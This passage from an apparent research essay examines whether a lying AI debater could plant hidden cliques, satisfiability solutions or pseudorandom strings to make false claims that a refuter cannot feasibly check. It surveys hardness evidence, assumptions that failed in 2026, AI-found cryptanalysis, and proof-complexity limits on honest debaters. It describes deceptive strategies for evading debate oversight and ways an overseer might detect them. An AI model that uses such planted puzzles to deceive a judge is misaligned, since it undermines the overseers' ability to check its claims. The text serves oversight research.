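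For a million vertices, going from $n^4$ to $n^{3.25}$ steps saves a factor of about 30,000 on paper. The practical saving would be smaller, if any, because the exponents leave out constant factors and rely on matrix multiplication methods too cumbersome to use. Either way, the gap between maker and refuter is polynomial, since the maker takes about $n^2$ steps and the refuter $n^{3.25}$.

If the maker keeps $k$ at $n^{0.38}$ instead, the clique becomes smaller relative to $\sqrt{n}$ as the graph grows, so the refuter has to guess more of its members. To use the spectral method, she must guess five members in a graph with a million vertices and ten in a graph with a trillion. The number of members she must guess grows with $\log n$, and so does the exponent in her running time.

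Exhaustive search has the same kind of running time. *The planted tensor problem over finite fields* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that tries every set of $3\log_2 n$ vertices and checks their common neighbours. One of these sets lies entirely inside the clique. A given vertex outside the clique has a $1/n^3$ chance of being adjacent to every vertex in that set, so the set's common neighbours are almost certainly just the rest of the clique. There are $n^{O(\log n)}$ sets to try, which makes the running time quasi-polynomial, meaning that it eventually exceeds every polynomial but grows far more slowly than an exponential.

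This is a weaker gap than cryptographers want. Suppose for simplicity that the best attack takes exactly $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps. The maker needs about 2,500 vertices, or 3 million pairs, to make the attack take $2^{128}$ steps. To raise that to $2^{256}$, he needs 65,536 vertices and 2 billion pairs, a puzzle more than 600 times as large. With a pseudorandom generator that nobody can attack much faster than by brute force, he would only have to double the length of the seed for the same increase.

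A debate overseer should find this mildly reassuring. On the same assumption, the exponent in the refuter's running time is 20 for a graph with a million vertices and only 40 for one with a trillion, which has $5 \times 10^{23}$ pairs of vertices and is too large for anyone to write down. To exceed a generous polynomial limit, the liar has to build enormous graphs and the judge has to receive them.

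### The evidence that nothing faster exists

The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a planted clique of size $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ half the time, for any constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/2. As with one-way functions, a proof would settle P versus NP, so researchers have proved that particular families of algorithms fail. Some of these results are much better evidence for the conjecture than others.

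The oldest result concerns the Metropolis process, a random search that keeps a current clique and repeatedly adds or drops a vertex, with a bias towards larger cliques. Jerrum showed in 1992 that from some starting points it cannot find cliques of size $n^\alpha$ in polynomial time if $\alpha$ is below 1/2. Chen, Mossel and Zadik (2022), in *Almost-Linear Planted Cliques Elude the Metropolis Process*, proved that it also fails from the most natural starting point, the empty clique, for a wide range of settings. They also found that it fails for every $\alpha$ below 1. A clique of size $n^{0.9}$ in a million-vertex graph has about 250,000 members, and counting neighbours finds it at once. Because the Metropolis process misses even cliques this easy to find, its failure on small ones is hardly evidence for the conjecture that small ones are hard to find.

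Statistical query algorithms are a much broader family. They cannot see the graph directly and can ask only for averages, such as the share of vertices connected to both of two given vertices, which they receive with some error. In *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012) studied a version with two groups of vertices and edges only between the groups. They proved a nearly optimal lower bound for cliques smaller than $n^{1/2-\delta}$, for any constant $\delta > 0$. Under the interpretation in the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), an algorithm needs an infeasible number of queries if the answers it receives are only as accurate as $n$ samples would make them. The bound covers local search, simulated annealing and the standard iterative methods of convex optimisation, but not algorithms that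 solve exact equations.

Low-degree polynomials are weighted sums of the signed shape counts that Kunisky and Mao use. The triangle count, for example, is a polynomial of degree 3. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, explains that all such algorithms fail, in a suitable sense, when $k$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$. The formula above suggests why. Each extra vertex weakens the signal, and there are enough larger shapes to make up for this only when they have on the order of $\log n$ vertices, but counting shapes of that size takes quasi-polynomial time. Wein regards these polynomials as capturing most of the best tools for such problems, so their failure is good evidence of hardness, but the general conjecture that it implies hardness has known counterexamples.

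Sum-of-squares programs work from the other direction. Given a graph, they try to prove that its largest clique is no bigger than some number. The program of degree $d$ takes about $n^{O(d)}$ steps. Barak, Hopkins and colleagues (2016), in *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, showed that on a purely random graph its bound is nearly always at least

$$n^{1/2 - c\sqrt{d/\log n}}$$

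for some constant $c > 0$. For any degree that grows more slowly than $\log n$, this is close to $\sqrt{n}$, while the true answer is about $2 \log_2 n$. Kunisky and Mao consider this evidence slightly weaker than the rest, because the bound doesn't quite cover cliques just below $\sqrt{n}$.

The four results would not cover an entirely new kind of algorithm. The worst-case problem also gives the conjecture little support. The strongest lower bounds for cliques assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

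### One conjecture or several

Hirahara and Shimizu pointed out in *Hardness Self-Amplification* (2023) that the name "planted clique conjecture" covers a family of conjectures. Some researchers assume that no efficient algorithm finds the clique most of the time. Others assume that none finds it even occasionally, or that none can tell a planted graph from an ordinary one. The difference matters to a liar, because an opponent who found the clique 10 per cent of the time would make lying risky.

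Hirahara and Shimizu (2024) proved in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* that most of these versions imply one another. In particular, if the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the clique with probability at least $1/n^c$, for any constant $c$.

The main step turns a very unreliable solver into a good one. Shimizu describes it in a note also called *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*. Suppose a solver succeeds on one planted graph in a million. We scatter the vertices of the graph we want to solve at random through a new random graph, then run the solver on the result. If it fails, we repeat with another random graph. Ignoring constants, the theorem requires the larger graph to have $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\delta^2$ times as many vertices as the original, where $\varepsilon$ is the solver's success rate and $\delta$ is the failure rate we will accept. Raising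 the success rate from one in a million to two in three therefore takes about 125 times as many vertices.

Planting a clique is therefore a one-way function if the conjecture holds. The input is a random graph together with a random set of $k$ vertices, and the output is the graph with that set turned into a clique. Inverting it means finding a clique of size $k$.

Hirahara and Shimizu found that proving the absence of a clique in typical random graphs belongs to a separate family of equivalent problems. So an efficient way to find planted cliques would not automatically let the judge check the true claims.

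### Traces of planting

Detecting a planted clique is easier than finding it. Our 200-member clique adds about 9,950 edges to a graph that has 250 billion. The edge count of a random graph of this size has a standard deviation of about 354,000, so the excess is 0.028 standard deviations. Given an even mix of planted and unplanted graphs, a judge who calls a graph planted whenever it has more edges than average will be right about 50.6 per cent of the time.

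That is nearly the best that any efficient judge can do, if the conjecture is true. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, proved that for large graphs no polynomial-time test beats edge counting by more than a vanishing proportion. (They let the clique's size vary slightly around $k$.)

The judge's advantage is proportional to $k^2/n$, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographers' sense, and it accumulates over many graphs. If an overseer averages the edge counts of 10,000 planted graphs from the same debater, the excess is 2.8 standard deviations. That would be fairly strong evidence that the debater is planting cliques, even though nobody has found one. With the pseudorandom generator, no polynomial number of claims would have exposed the debater.

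Even specialists can overlook this trace. Hirahara and Shimizu cite a published conjecture that no efficient test could gain an advantage greater than $1/n$, but counting edges gives a larger one. The results that relied on the conjecture therefore do not hold as stated, though Hirahara and Shimizu show how to repair them.

A maker can remove the trace with a method from Nagda and Raghavendra, which efficiently samples graphs with large cliques by slightly changing how often each planted graph comes up and then adding a little noise. If the conjecture holds, every efficient test then has an advantage below $1/n^{D}$, for any constant $D$ the maker chooses in advance.

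Planted satisfiability problems have the same difficulty. The two 3SAT samplers of Abadi and colleagues failed because a solver could count single variables in one case and pairs in the other. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013) turn this into a general measure in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*. For clauses with $k$ parts, let $r$ be the size of the smallest group of parts whose pattern of right and wrong is not perfectly even. Known algorithms need about $n^{r/2}$ clauses to recover the secret values, apart from some special cases, and Feldman, Perkins and Vempala prove a matching lower bound for statistical algorithms.

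To make $r$ as large as possible, the maker can use only clauses in which an odd number of parts are right. With three parts, this leaves four patterns: one right part in any of the three positions, or all three right. Each part is right in two of the four patterns, and each pair of parts takes each combination of right and wrong exactly once, so counting single parts or pairs reveals nothing.

But "an odd number of these are right" is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and a solver can collect these equations and solve them for the secret values by Gaussian elimination. The planting that leaves the least statistical trace is therefore one of the easiest to break. Gaussian elimination is also the standard example of an algorithm outside the statistical query model, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on lower bounds in that model.

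Mixing in a small share of completely random clauses defeats Gaussian elimination. But the secret values violate one in eight of the random three-part clauses, so the liar has to change his claim. If 5 per cent of the clauses are random, the secret values satisfy about 99.4 per cent of all the clauses, and he must claim that no assignment satisfies that many.

If he wants every clause to hold, he can settle for a slightly smaller $r$. Take 1,000 variables and clauses of five parts, with $r = 4$. Random formulas of this kind almost never have a solution once there are more than about 22,000 clauses, so the claim "this formula has no solution" would normally be true. The known statistical methods need about a million clauses to recover the planted values. The maker can choose any number in between, although he also has to check that his clauses don't reduce to equations. (Feldman and colleagues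 found that almost all planting rules pass this test.)

Physicists call such methods "quiet planting", a term that *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) uses for planting that changes the properties of the random puzzles only minimally. This is easy for some problems. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) reports that for problems such as graph colouring, many properties of planted and ordinary puzzles are quantitatively identical. In colouring, the maker assigns colours first and then draws random edges between vertices of different colours. All the colours play the same role, so a vertex's number of neighbours does not reveal its colour.

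Quiet planting is useful for testing software. In *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*, Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) show how to plant several solutions at once, at any chosen distances from each other. A US defence research programme used their formulas to test solvers, and they count these formulas among the hardest in the programme. The formulas also need some noise to resist Gaussian elimination.

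### Codes built on cliques

The liar would need a trapdoor to answer questions that somebody else chose, and a planted clique doesn't obviously give him one. Cryptographers have looked for such a trapdoor for years. A polynomial-time attack recovers the secret key of one scheme inspired by cliques in a modified random graph.

Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, built public-key encryption from the standard planted clique problem and a second assumption, which concerns a long list of linear equations. Each equation has only a few unknowns, and a small share of the right-hand sides are wrong. The researchers assume that no efficient algorithm can tell such a list from one whose right-hand sides are all random. The planted graph determines which unknowns appear in which equations, and this gives the trapdoor its hidden structure. No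 one had known how to build public-key encryption from either assumption alone, and building it from planted clique alone is still an open problem.

Their version of the planted clique assumption is also stronger than the usual one. It requires the problem to be hard even for algorithms that run for $n^{\log^{\alpha} n}$ steps, for some constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which is more than polynomial time. The assumption couldn't be much stronger, because exhaustive search already solves the problem in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps.

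Liu and colleagues try to avoid this limit by replacing the graph with about $n/\log n$ matrices of size $n \times n$, whose entries come from a finite number system with $q$ elements. Each matrix turns a pair of vectors into a number. The maker plants a $d$-dimensional space of vectors in which every pair gives zero for every matrix. This space is the algebraic counterpart of a group of people who are all strangers, and such a group is as hard to find in a random graph as a clique.

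Searching for such a space takes far longer, because even a small puzzle has exponentially many vectors to try. Liu and colleagues' exhaustive method takes $q^{O(n \log n)}$ steps. They found a polynomial-time algorithm for $d \geq n/2$, but they conjecture that the problem is exponentially hard when $d$ is $n/C$ for some constant $C$ of at least 3. If they are right, a liar could get a very large gap from a puzzle with only about $n^3/\log n$ entries. So far the evidence is their own attempts at algorithms and some experiments with software for solving polynomial equations. The planted clique conjecture has much more evidence behind it.

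## The record of hardness assumptions that failed

Nobody has proved that factoring, planted clique or any other problem a liar might use is hard on average. Calling a falsehood hard to refute therefore means that refuting it takes a lot of computation with the best known method. The evidence that no better method exists is mostly that capable people have looked for one and failed. Such evidence has been wrong before, and many new cases appeared in 2026.

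### Random-looking puzzles that were easy

Suppose a maker writes down 1,100 linear equations modulo 2 in 1,000 unknowns. He either takes the right-hand sides from a secret solution or flips coins for them. Any few of the equations look the same in both cases. But Gaussian elimination quickly finds at least 100 independent ways to add equations together so that all the unknowns cancel. If there is a secret solution, the right-hand sides in each of these sums must add to 0, whereas with coin flips the probability that they all do is at most $2^{-100}$.

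Low-degree polynomials, the signed shape counts from the planted clique problem, miss this completely. To measure how well they separate planted instances $P$ from ordinary ones $Q$, researchers use the low-degree advantage,

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}(P,Q) = \max_{\deg f \le D} \frac{\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q f}}.$$

The advantage is the largest gap, in standard deviations, that any polynomial of degree at most $D$ can produce. Counting edges gave a gap of 0.028 for the 200-member clique. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) note in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* that the advantage for planted linear equations is exactly zero even when the degree is proportional to the number of unknowns.

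For years, a good reply to this example was that Gaussian elimination is fragile. If 1 per cent of the right-hand sides are wrong, a sum of 500 equations is right only about 50.002 per cent of the time. In 2018 Hopkins therefore conjectured that a low advantage implies hardness if the maker adds some noise and shuffles the labels of the vertices.

Buhai and colleagues disproved the general form of this conjecture. Error-correcting codes are algebraic, like linear equations, but tolerate noise by design. The researchers hid such a code in a graph so that the advantage was zero up to degree nearly $n$. Under the conjecture, recognising the noisy graphs should have taken close to exponential time, but a decoding algorithm does it in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps.

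That still left open whether the conjecture held for polynomial-time algorithms. With help from OpenAI's models, Mao (2026) showed in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* that it does not. In Mao's planted graphs, every small set of edges is perfectly random. The test for telling these graphs from ordinary ones picks a few reference vertices and about $\sqrt{n}$ others. For each of the others, it lists the edges to the reference vertices and products of small groups of those edges. In an ordinary graph these lists are almost always linearly independent, but in a planted one they are not.

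Adding noise doesn't help the maker hide the dependence here, because each list involves so few edges. With 50 reference vertices and 1 per cent of the edges redrawn, about 60 per cent of the lists contain no redrawn edges. In a large enough graph, those lists alone reveal the dependence. The test takes about $n^2$ steps, no more than reading the graph.

The two results weaken one of the main arguments that planted cliques are hard to find, though neither makes them easier to find. The argument now needs an extra condition that rules out hidden algebra, and Mao leaves open what that condition should be. Wein had already warned against overconfidence in conjectures based on this method. A liar who relies on the method might plant a secret that passes every statistical test he knows but that an opponent can find with linear algebra.

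### Broken schemes built on unbroken problems

A liar also has to generate his puzzles in a particular way, which can introduce a weakness that the general problem doesn't have. Chen and Jones's 2024 attack recovers the secret key of an encryption scheme related to planted clique, but the planted clique conjecture has not been refuted. SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, failed in a similar way in 2022. Its users had to publish extra points on a curve, and Castryck and Decru used those points to break it at its full parameter sizes, but nobody has shown that the general problem behind SIKE is easy.

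The best-documented recent case is HAWK, a digital signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the shortest step between two points of such a grid seems very hard in hundreds of dimensions. In May 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, advanced HAWK to the third round of its competition for new signature schemes. On 28 July two Anthropic researchers published an attack found by the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

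The attack exploits a symmetry. In 2025 van Gent and Pulles had proved that a suitable hidden symmetry would halve the size of the problem, but they knew of none in HAWK. The model found one in the number system that HAWK's designers had chosen. For HAWK-512, an attacker now needs to find shortest vectors in 257 dimensions, whereas the designers' estimates had assumed an attack on a lattice of 1,024. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) gives these costs for recovering a key, in elementary operations:

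| Version | Best attack before | After (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ |

The attack cut the work needed to break HAWK-512 by a factor of about four trillion, but it still takes exponential time and is far beyond any computer. The researchers broke only a pair of small HAWK-256 challenge keys, in a few hours on one server. No deployed system used HAWK, and the attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related signature scheme, or to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main lattice standards.

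At the same time, Anthropic announced a better attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, the standard cipher for encrypting data. The attack requires the encryptions of $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

Each of the two results cost about $100,000 in model use. That is low enough to worry a liar who depends on one type of puzzle, because the discovery only has to be paid for once, and anyone can then use the method against every claim of the same type.

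### Refutations too large to use

Some much older assumptions failed in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of $n$ places, and the textbook method takes about $n^3$. Theorists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and used this to argue that many other problems were hard too.

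*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent for 3SUM to 1.9992 and the exponent for APSP to 2.9995. Claude discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in the proof language Lean. The algorithm adapts a fast matrix multiplication method to compute only the entries it needs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried much the same idea with different algebraic identities, without success.

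According to a draft reproduced in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), two years after it was written, people had believed the old exponents because many had tried to do better and failed. There is a further reason to believe that P differs from NP, since a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. The draft's author wished for a comparable theorem about 3SUM but doubted that one was possible.

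Theorists knew of 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM, so a faster algorithm for one would speed up all of them. The many separate failures to find one could therefore look like more evidence of hardness than they were. An overseer should be similarly careful about a family of puzzles that are all hard for the same reason.

A liar could use 3SUM by taking a list of a million numbers, hiding three among them that add up to zero, and denying that they exist. If we ignore the algorithm's enormous constant factors, the new exponent saves the refuter about 1 per cent of the work, and the list would need about $2^{1250}$ numbers for the saving to reach half. No one has made a similar improvement for the problems of finding four or more numbers that add up to zero.

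Three weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. Computational Complexity gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, so no constant $c > 0$ gives a lower bound of $2^{cn}$. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its version on 16 October with no human input. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within a month.

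Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* shows that OpenAI's algorithm tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula large enough for the algorithm to improve on this brute-force search. The algorithm therefore poses no threat to a liar who plants a solution in a 3SAT formula and denies that it exists.

OpenAI's algorithm damages some of the theory beyond the lower bounds for cliques. Ilango and Lombardi's near-optimal one-way functions rely on the assumption that SAT takes nearly brute-force time. Faster methods already existed for 3SAT and for clauses of any other fixed length, but the saving shrank towards nothing as the clauses got longer. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm has the form above for every fixed clause length, so such formulas no longer support the assumption. The assumption could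 still be true for arbitrary programs, because translating a program into a 3SAT formula adds a variable for roughly every step, and the extra variables cancel the saving.

Anthropic's lattice results of November also concern very large sizes. Its most prominent finding is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. The ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards both use these lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes encryption faster. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the algorithm needs vastly more computation against these standards than earlier attacks do. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions.

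The speed-up appears only as each structured component of the lattice grows. The standards keep that size at 256 and add components to increase security. Anthropic found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

Such results can still matter even though nobody can run them. The panel expects the quantum attack to improve soon. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices, for ordinary computers, that already use OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis. These are only slightly faster than exponential time, but they appeared about a month after the refutation.

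### What has survived

Proposed attacks can also fail. In June 2026 four researchers proposed a polynomial-time attack on HAWK that depended on unproven assumptions about numbers. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes implementing the attack with AI help in about two days. If the claim was right, going from dimension 8 to dimension 16 should have raised the number of attempts about eightfold, but the quantity that governs that number rose about 360-fold, from 242 to 87,330. The attack is therefore almost certainly not polynomial. In August a proposed quantum algorithm for another problem important to lattice cryptography also turned out not to work.

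Planted clique has held up well. Since 1998, no polynomial-time algorithm has been shown to reliably find planted cliques smaller than a constant times $\sqrt{n}$ in a graph with $n$ vertices. Full AES has also survived, as have ML-KEM and ML-DSA at the sizes people use.

An assumption's survival is also better evidence when the attackers are stronger. CIRG treats Anthropic's failure to improve the attacks on unstructured lattices, together with new theorems in their favour, as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. It is hard to say how much evidence of this kind exists, because unsuccessful attacks usually aren't published. The panel has asked AI labs to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

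One hardness conjecture did become a theorem in 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a result that *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes as addressing a mathematical cousin of P versus NP. It concerns the permanent, which is the determinant of a table of numbers with all the minus signs changed to plus. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. The theorem is that a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, which is enough to compute the determinant of a table of any size, is not enough for the permanent.

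The theorem doesn't give a liar what he needs, because it limits formulas made of additions and multiplications, while a refuter's computer can also inspect digits, compare numbers and choose what to do next. It also doesn't provide puzzles that are typically hard and whose makers know the answers. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't do that, since Heuristica and Pessiland, which have no one-way functions, would both remain possible.

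### Old lies and new solvers

How hard a lie is to refute depends on who is trying and when. Between 2023 and 2024 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi ran a public contest to break McEliece encryption, which hides a secret error-correcting code inside a public table of bits. The contest numbered each puzzle by the base-2 logarithm of the work a crude search would take. When it closed in May 2024, the hardest puzzle anyone had solved was number 83. Two years later Saarinen solved number 252 in about six minutes on a laptop, using a method that came out of AI experiments.

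Someone who had based a false claim on that puzzle in 2024 would have been safe then and exposed by 2026. The puzzle hadn't changed, and a somewhat faster computer had little to do with it. (Its settings were unusual, and the method doesn't break the standard version of McEliece.)

Hardness also depends on who is trying to solve the problem, because some methods are secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards or anything in the November lattice papers.

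According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades on 2 December, citing private disclosures from AI companies. US agencies said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

If any of these weaknesses is practical to exploit, a few people can now refute claims that everyone else could not feasibly refute. But both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from developing attacks on widely used cryptography, so a debater with those safeguards might refuse to carry out a refutation it could find.

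An overseer can benefit somewhat from progress by keeping old debate transcripts and giving the unresolved claims to each new model. A debater that expects this has a reason to avoid lies that later models could expose. But training may reward a lie, and people may act on it, before it is refuted. The liar can also switch to problems that the newest solvers still can't solve. And if the opponent is a copy of the liar, it can't use a method that hasn't been discovered yet.

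## Claims that are true but have no short proof

An overseer can require debaters to prove their claims only if true claims are easy enough to prove, and in the planted models they don't seem to be.

An honest debater makes a million-vertex graph by flipping a coin for each possible edge, then claims that it has no clique of 200 vertices. She has very good reason to believe this, because a clique that large almost never appears by chance. But the judge sees only the graph, and a liar who has planted such a clique in a graph can make the same claim. To convince the judge, the honest debater needs an argument that works for her graph and fails for every graph that has a clique of 200, and nobody knows a short one.

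### Certifying that a clique is absent

Complexity theorists call a procedure that supplies such arguments a refutation algorithm. It refutes the statement that a clique exists, so here the honest debater is the one who wants the algorithm. Hirahara and Shimizu set two conditions. The algorithm must be unlikely to report that a graph has no clique of size $k$ for every graph that contains one, and it must report that there is no such clique for a stated share of random graphs.

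The algorithm has to handle every graph, which is harder than telling planted graphs from random ones. Counting each vertex's neighbours easily reveals a planted clique of 9,000 in the million-vertex graph. But a careful maker could bring the counts back to normal by deleting about 4,500 of each member's edges to outsiders, so normal counts don't prove that the graph has no such clique.

The spectral method can prove that a graph has no clique above a certain size. It uses a table with +1 for each pair of vertices joined by an edge, −1 for each pair not joined, and 0 on the diagonal. Multiplying this table by a list that has 1 for every member of a clique of size $k$ and 0 for every other vertex gives $k-1$ in each member's entry. The table's largest eigenvalue is therefore at least $k-1$, whatever the maker does to the other edges. In a random graph with a million vertices, the largest eigenvalue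 is about 2,000, so computing it proves that no clique has more than about 2,001 members.

The largest clique nearly always has 33 members, so a wide range of true claims remains unproved. The debater can do better by splitting the problem into cases. Seven connected vertices have about 7,800 common neighbours, among which the largest stretch is about 177, too small for the other 193 members of a clique of 200. Repeating this calculation for every clique of seven vertices would prove that the graph has no clique of 200, but there are about $10^{32}$ cliques of seven to check. A refuter using the same method to find a planted clique needs only about $3 \times 10^{15}$ tries, because she can stop at the first guess that succeeds.

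Hirahara and Shimizu proved that if a polynomial-time refutation algorithm can rule out cliques of size $n^{1/2-\alpha}$, for some constant $\alpha > 0$, in just one random graph in $n^c$, then another can do so, for some possibly different $\alpha$, in all but an exponentially small share of random graphs. Such refutation algorithms exist if and only if some algorithm decides whether a graph has a clique of that size, is correct on every graph, and takes polynomial time on average over random ones. The deciding algorithm yields a refutation algorithm when run with a time limit, since the refutation algorithm can rule out a clique if the answer "no clique" arrives in time and otherwise decline to answer.

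### How long the proofs must be

The honest debater wouldn't need an efficient algorithm if she had a short proof, however she found it. Proof complexity is the study of how long proofs must be in a given proof system, a set of rules for writing proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Cook and Reckhow showed that NP differs from coNP exactly when every proof system lacks short proofs for some truths of propositional logic (recounted in Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*). Nobody has proved that NP differs from coNP, so researchers study one system at a time.

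We can prove that a graph has no clique of size $k$ by writing "this graph has a clique of size $k$" as a logical formula and deriving a contradiction. One compact encoding identifies each clique member by a binary number, which requires 4,000 true-or-false variables for 200 members and a million vertices. The clauses forbid choosing two vertices that have no edge between them.

*Average-Case Hardness of Binary-Encoded Clique in Proof and Communication Complexity* (de Rezende, Engström and colleagues, 2026) proves that such proofs must be exponentially long in two systems, cutting planes and resolution over parities. Every line of a cutting planes proof is an inequality. For example, dividing $2x + 2y \geq 1$ by 2 and rounding up gives $x + y \geq 1$, because $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers. The proof is finished when it reaches the contradiction $0 \geq 1$. Resolution over parities works with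 equations modulo 2, so it includes Gaussian elimination. The bound for that system applies only if no chain of steps is longer than about $m^{1.5}$, where $m$ is the number of variables.

The table gives these bounds for random graphs with $N$ vertices and a suitable edge density, together with an earlier bound that de Rezende and colleagues cite. In each row, $c$ is some positive constant.

| Proof system | Methods it covers | Minimum length of a proof |
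|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Core reasoning of SAT solvers | $N^{ck}$ |
| Cutting planes | Cutting-plane methods in integer optimisation | $2^{N^c}$ |
| Resolution over parities, limited depth | Case analysis with linear equations modulo 2 | $2^{N^c}$ |

Unlike the assumptions that failed in October, these are theorems, so no new algorithm can overturn them. De Rezende and colleagues also mention a bound for every proof system, but it depends on a nondeterministic version of the exponential-time hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm refutes that version too, because a record of its run on an unsatisfiable formula is a proof that the formula has no solution.

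The theorems do not yet cover the honest debater's problem. The two new bounds are for dense graphs. In the main example for cutting planes, a million-vertex graph would have 90 per cent of its possible edges, and the claim would be that it has no clique of 1,000 vertices. For graphs whose edges are chosen by fair coin flips, the cutting planes bound is trivial. The constant $c$ in the main example is also only 1/12. Ignoring constant factors, the exponent is therefore about 3 for a million vertices and doesn't reach 128 until the graph has about $2 \times 10^{25}$ vertices.

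Researchers know much less about stronger systems such as Extended Frege, which is roughly textbook propositional logic with abbreviations. Nobody has proved that any family of truths lacks short proofs in it. According to Hsieh and colleagues, the only known way to certify that a formula has no short Extended Frege proof is to search through all the short proofs. So a debater who says "my claim is true, but it has no short proof" is making another claim that something doesn't exist, and she probably can't prove it.

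### Strings that no seed produces

The claim "no seed produces this string" is true of almost every string and false of every output of the generator $G$. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026) studies two ways the true claims can be hard to prove. $G$ is a *demi-bits generator* if no proof system has short proofs of the claim for a large share of strings. It is a *proof complexity generator* against a given system if that system has no short proof of the claim for any string. The second condition looks much stronger, since under the first an honest debater who can choose her string might still find one with a short proof.

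Every demi-bits generator provably contains proof complexity generators. Keeping a random selection of its output positions and discarding the rest gives a proof complexity generator with constant probability.

The proof is short. Let $S$ be the set of strings for which the system has no short proof. $S$ shatters a set of positions if its members show every possible pattern of 0s and 1s there. For instance, the strings 00, 01 and 11 shatter each position separately but not both together, because 10 is missing. By Pajor's lemma, $S$ shatters at least as many sets of positions as it has members. The three strings above shatter three sets, counting the empty set. So if $S$ contains half of all strings, it shatters at least half of all sets of positions.

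Suppose the system had a short proof that no seed produces a particular pattern at the positions in one of these shattered sets. Some string in $S$ has that pattern there, so the same proof would show that no seed produces that string. But the system has no short proof of this for any string in $S$, so it has no short proof for the pattern either.

Demi-bits generators are, roughly, pseudorandom generators that stay secure against an adversary who can guess proofs. Nobody has proved that they exist. Krajíček conjectured that a single proof complexity generator defeats every proof system. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (Ren, Wang and Zhong, 2025) shows a weaker version, that every proof system has some generator that defeats it, provided that demi-bits generators with enough extra output exist. In that case, switching to a better proof system would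 not help an honest debater, because another generator would defeat that system too.

Such claims also arise when no liar has designed them. Shannon proved in 1949 that almost every function from $n$ bits to one bit needs a circuit of about $2^n/n$ gates, which is around 50,000 gates for 20 bits. The best proven lower bound for an explicitly described function is only slightly above $3n$, or about 60 gates for 20 bits. "No small circuit computes this function" has the same form as "no seed produces this string", with the circuit's description as the seed. Razborov and Rudich showed that if secure one-way functions exist, no efficient test can certify that claim for a constant fraction of functions without sometimes certifying it falsely.

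### Putting the burden on the speaker

The judge can still choose to accept only claims that come with a proof, so nobody has to refute the rest. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, takes this view of software and would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It wouldn't matter if the AI wrote a nonsensical proof, since a small proof checker would reject it.

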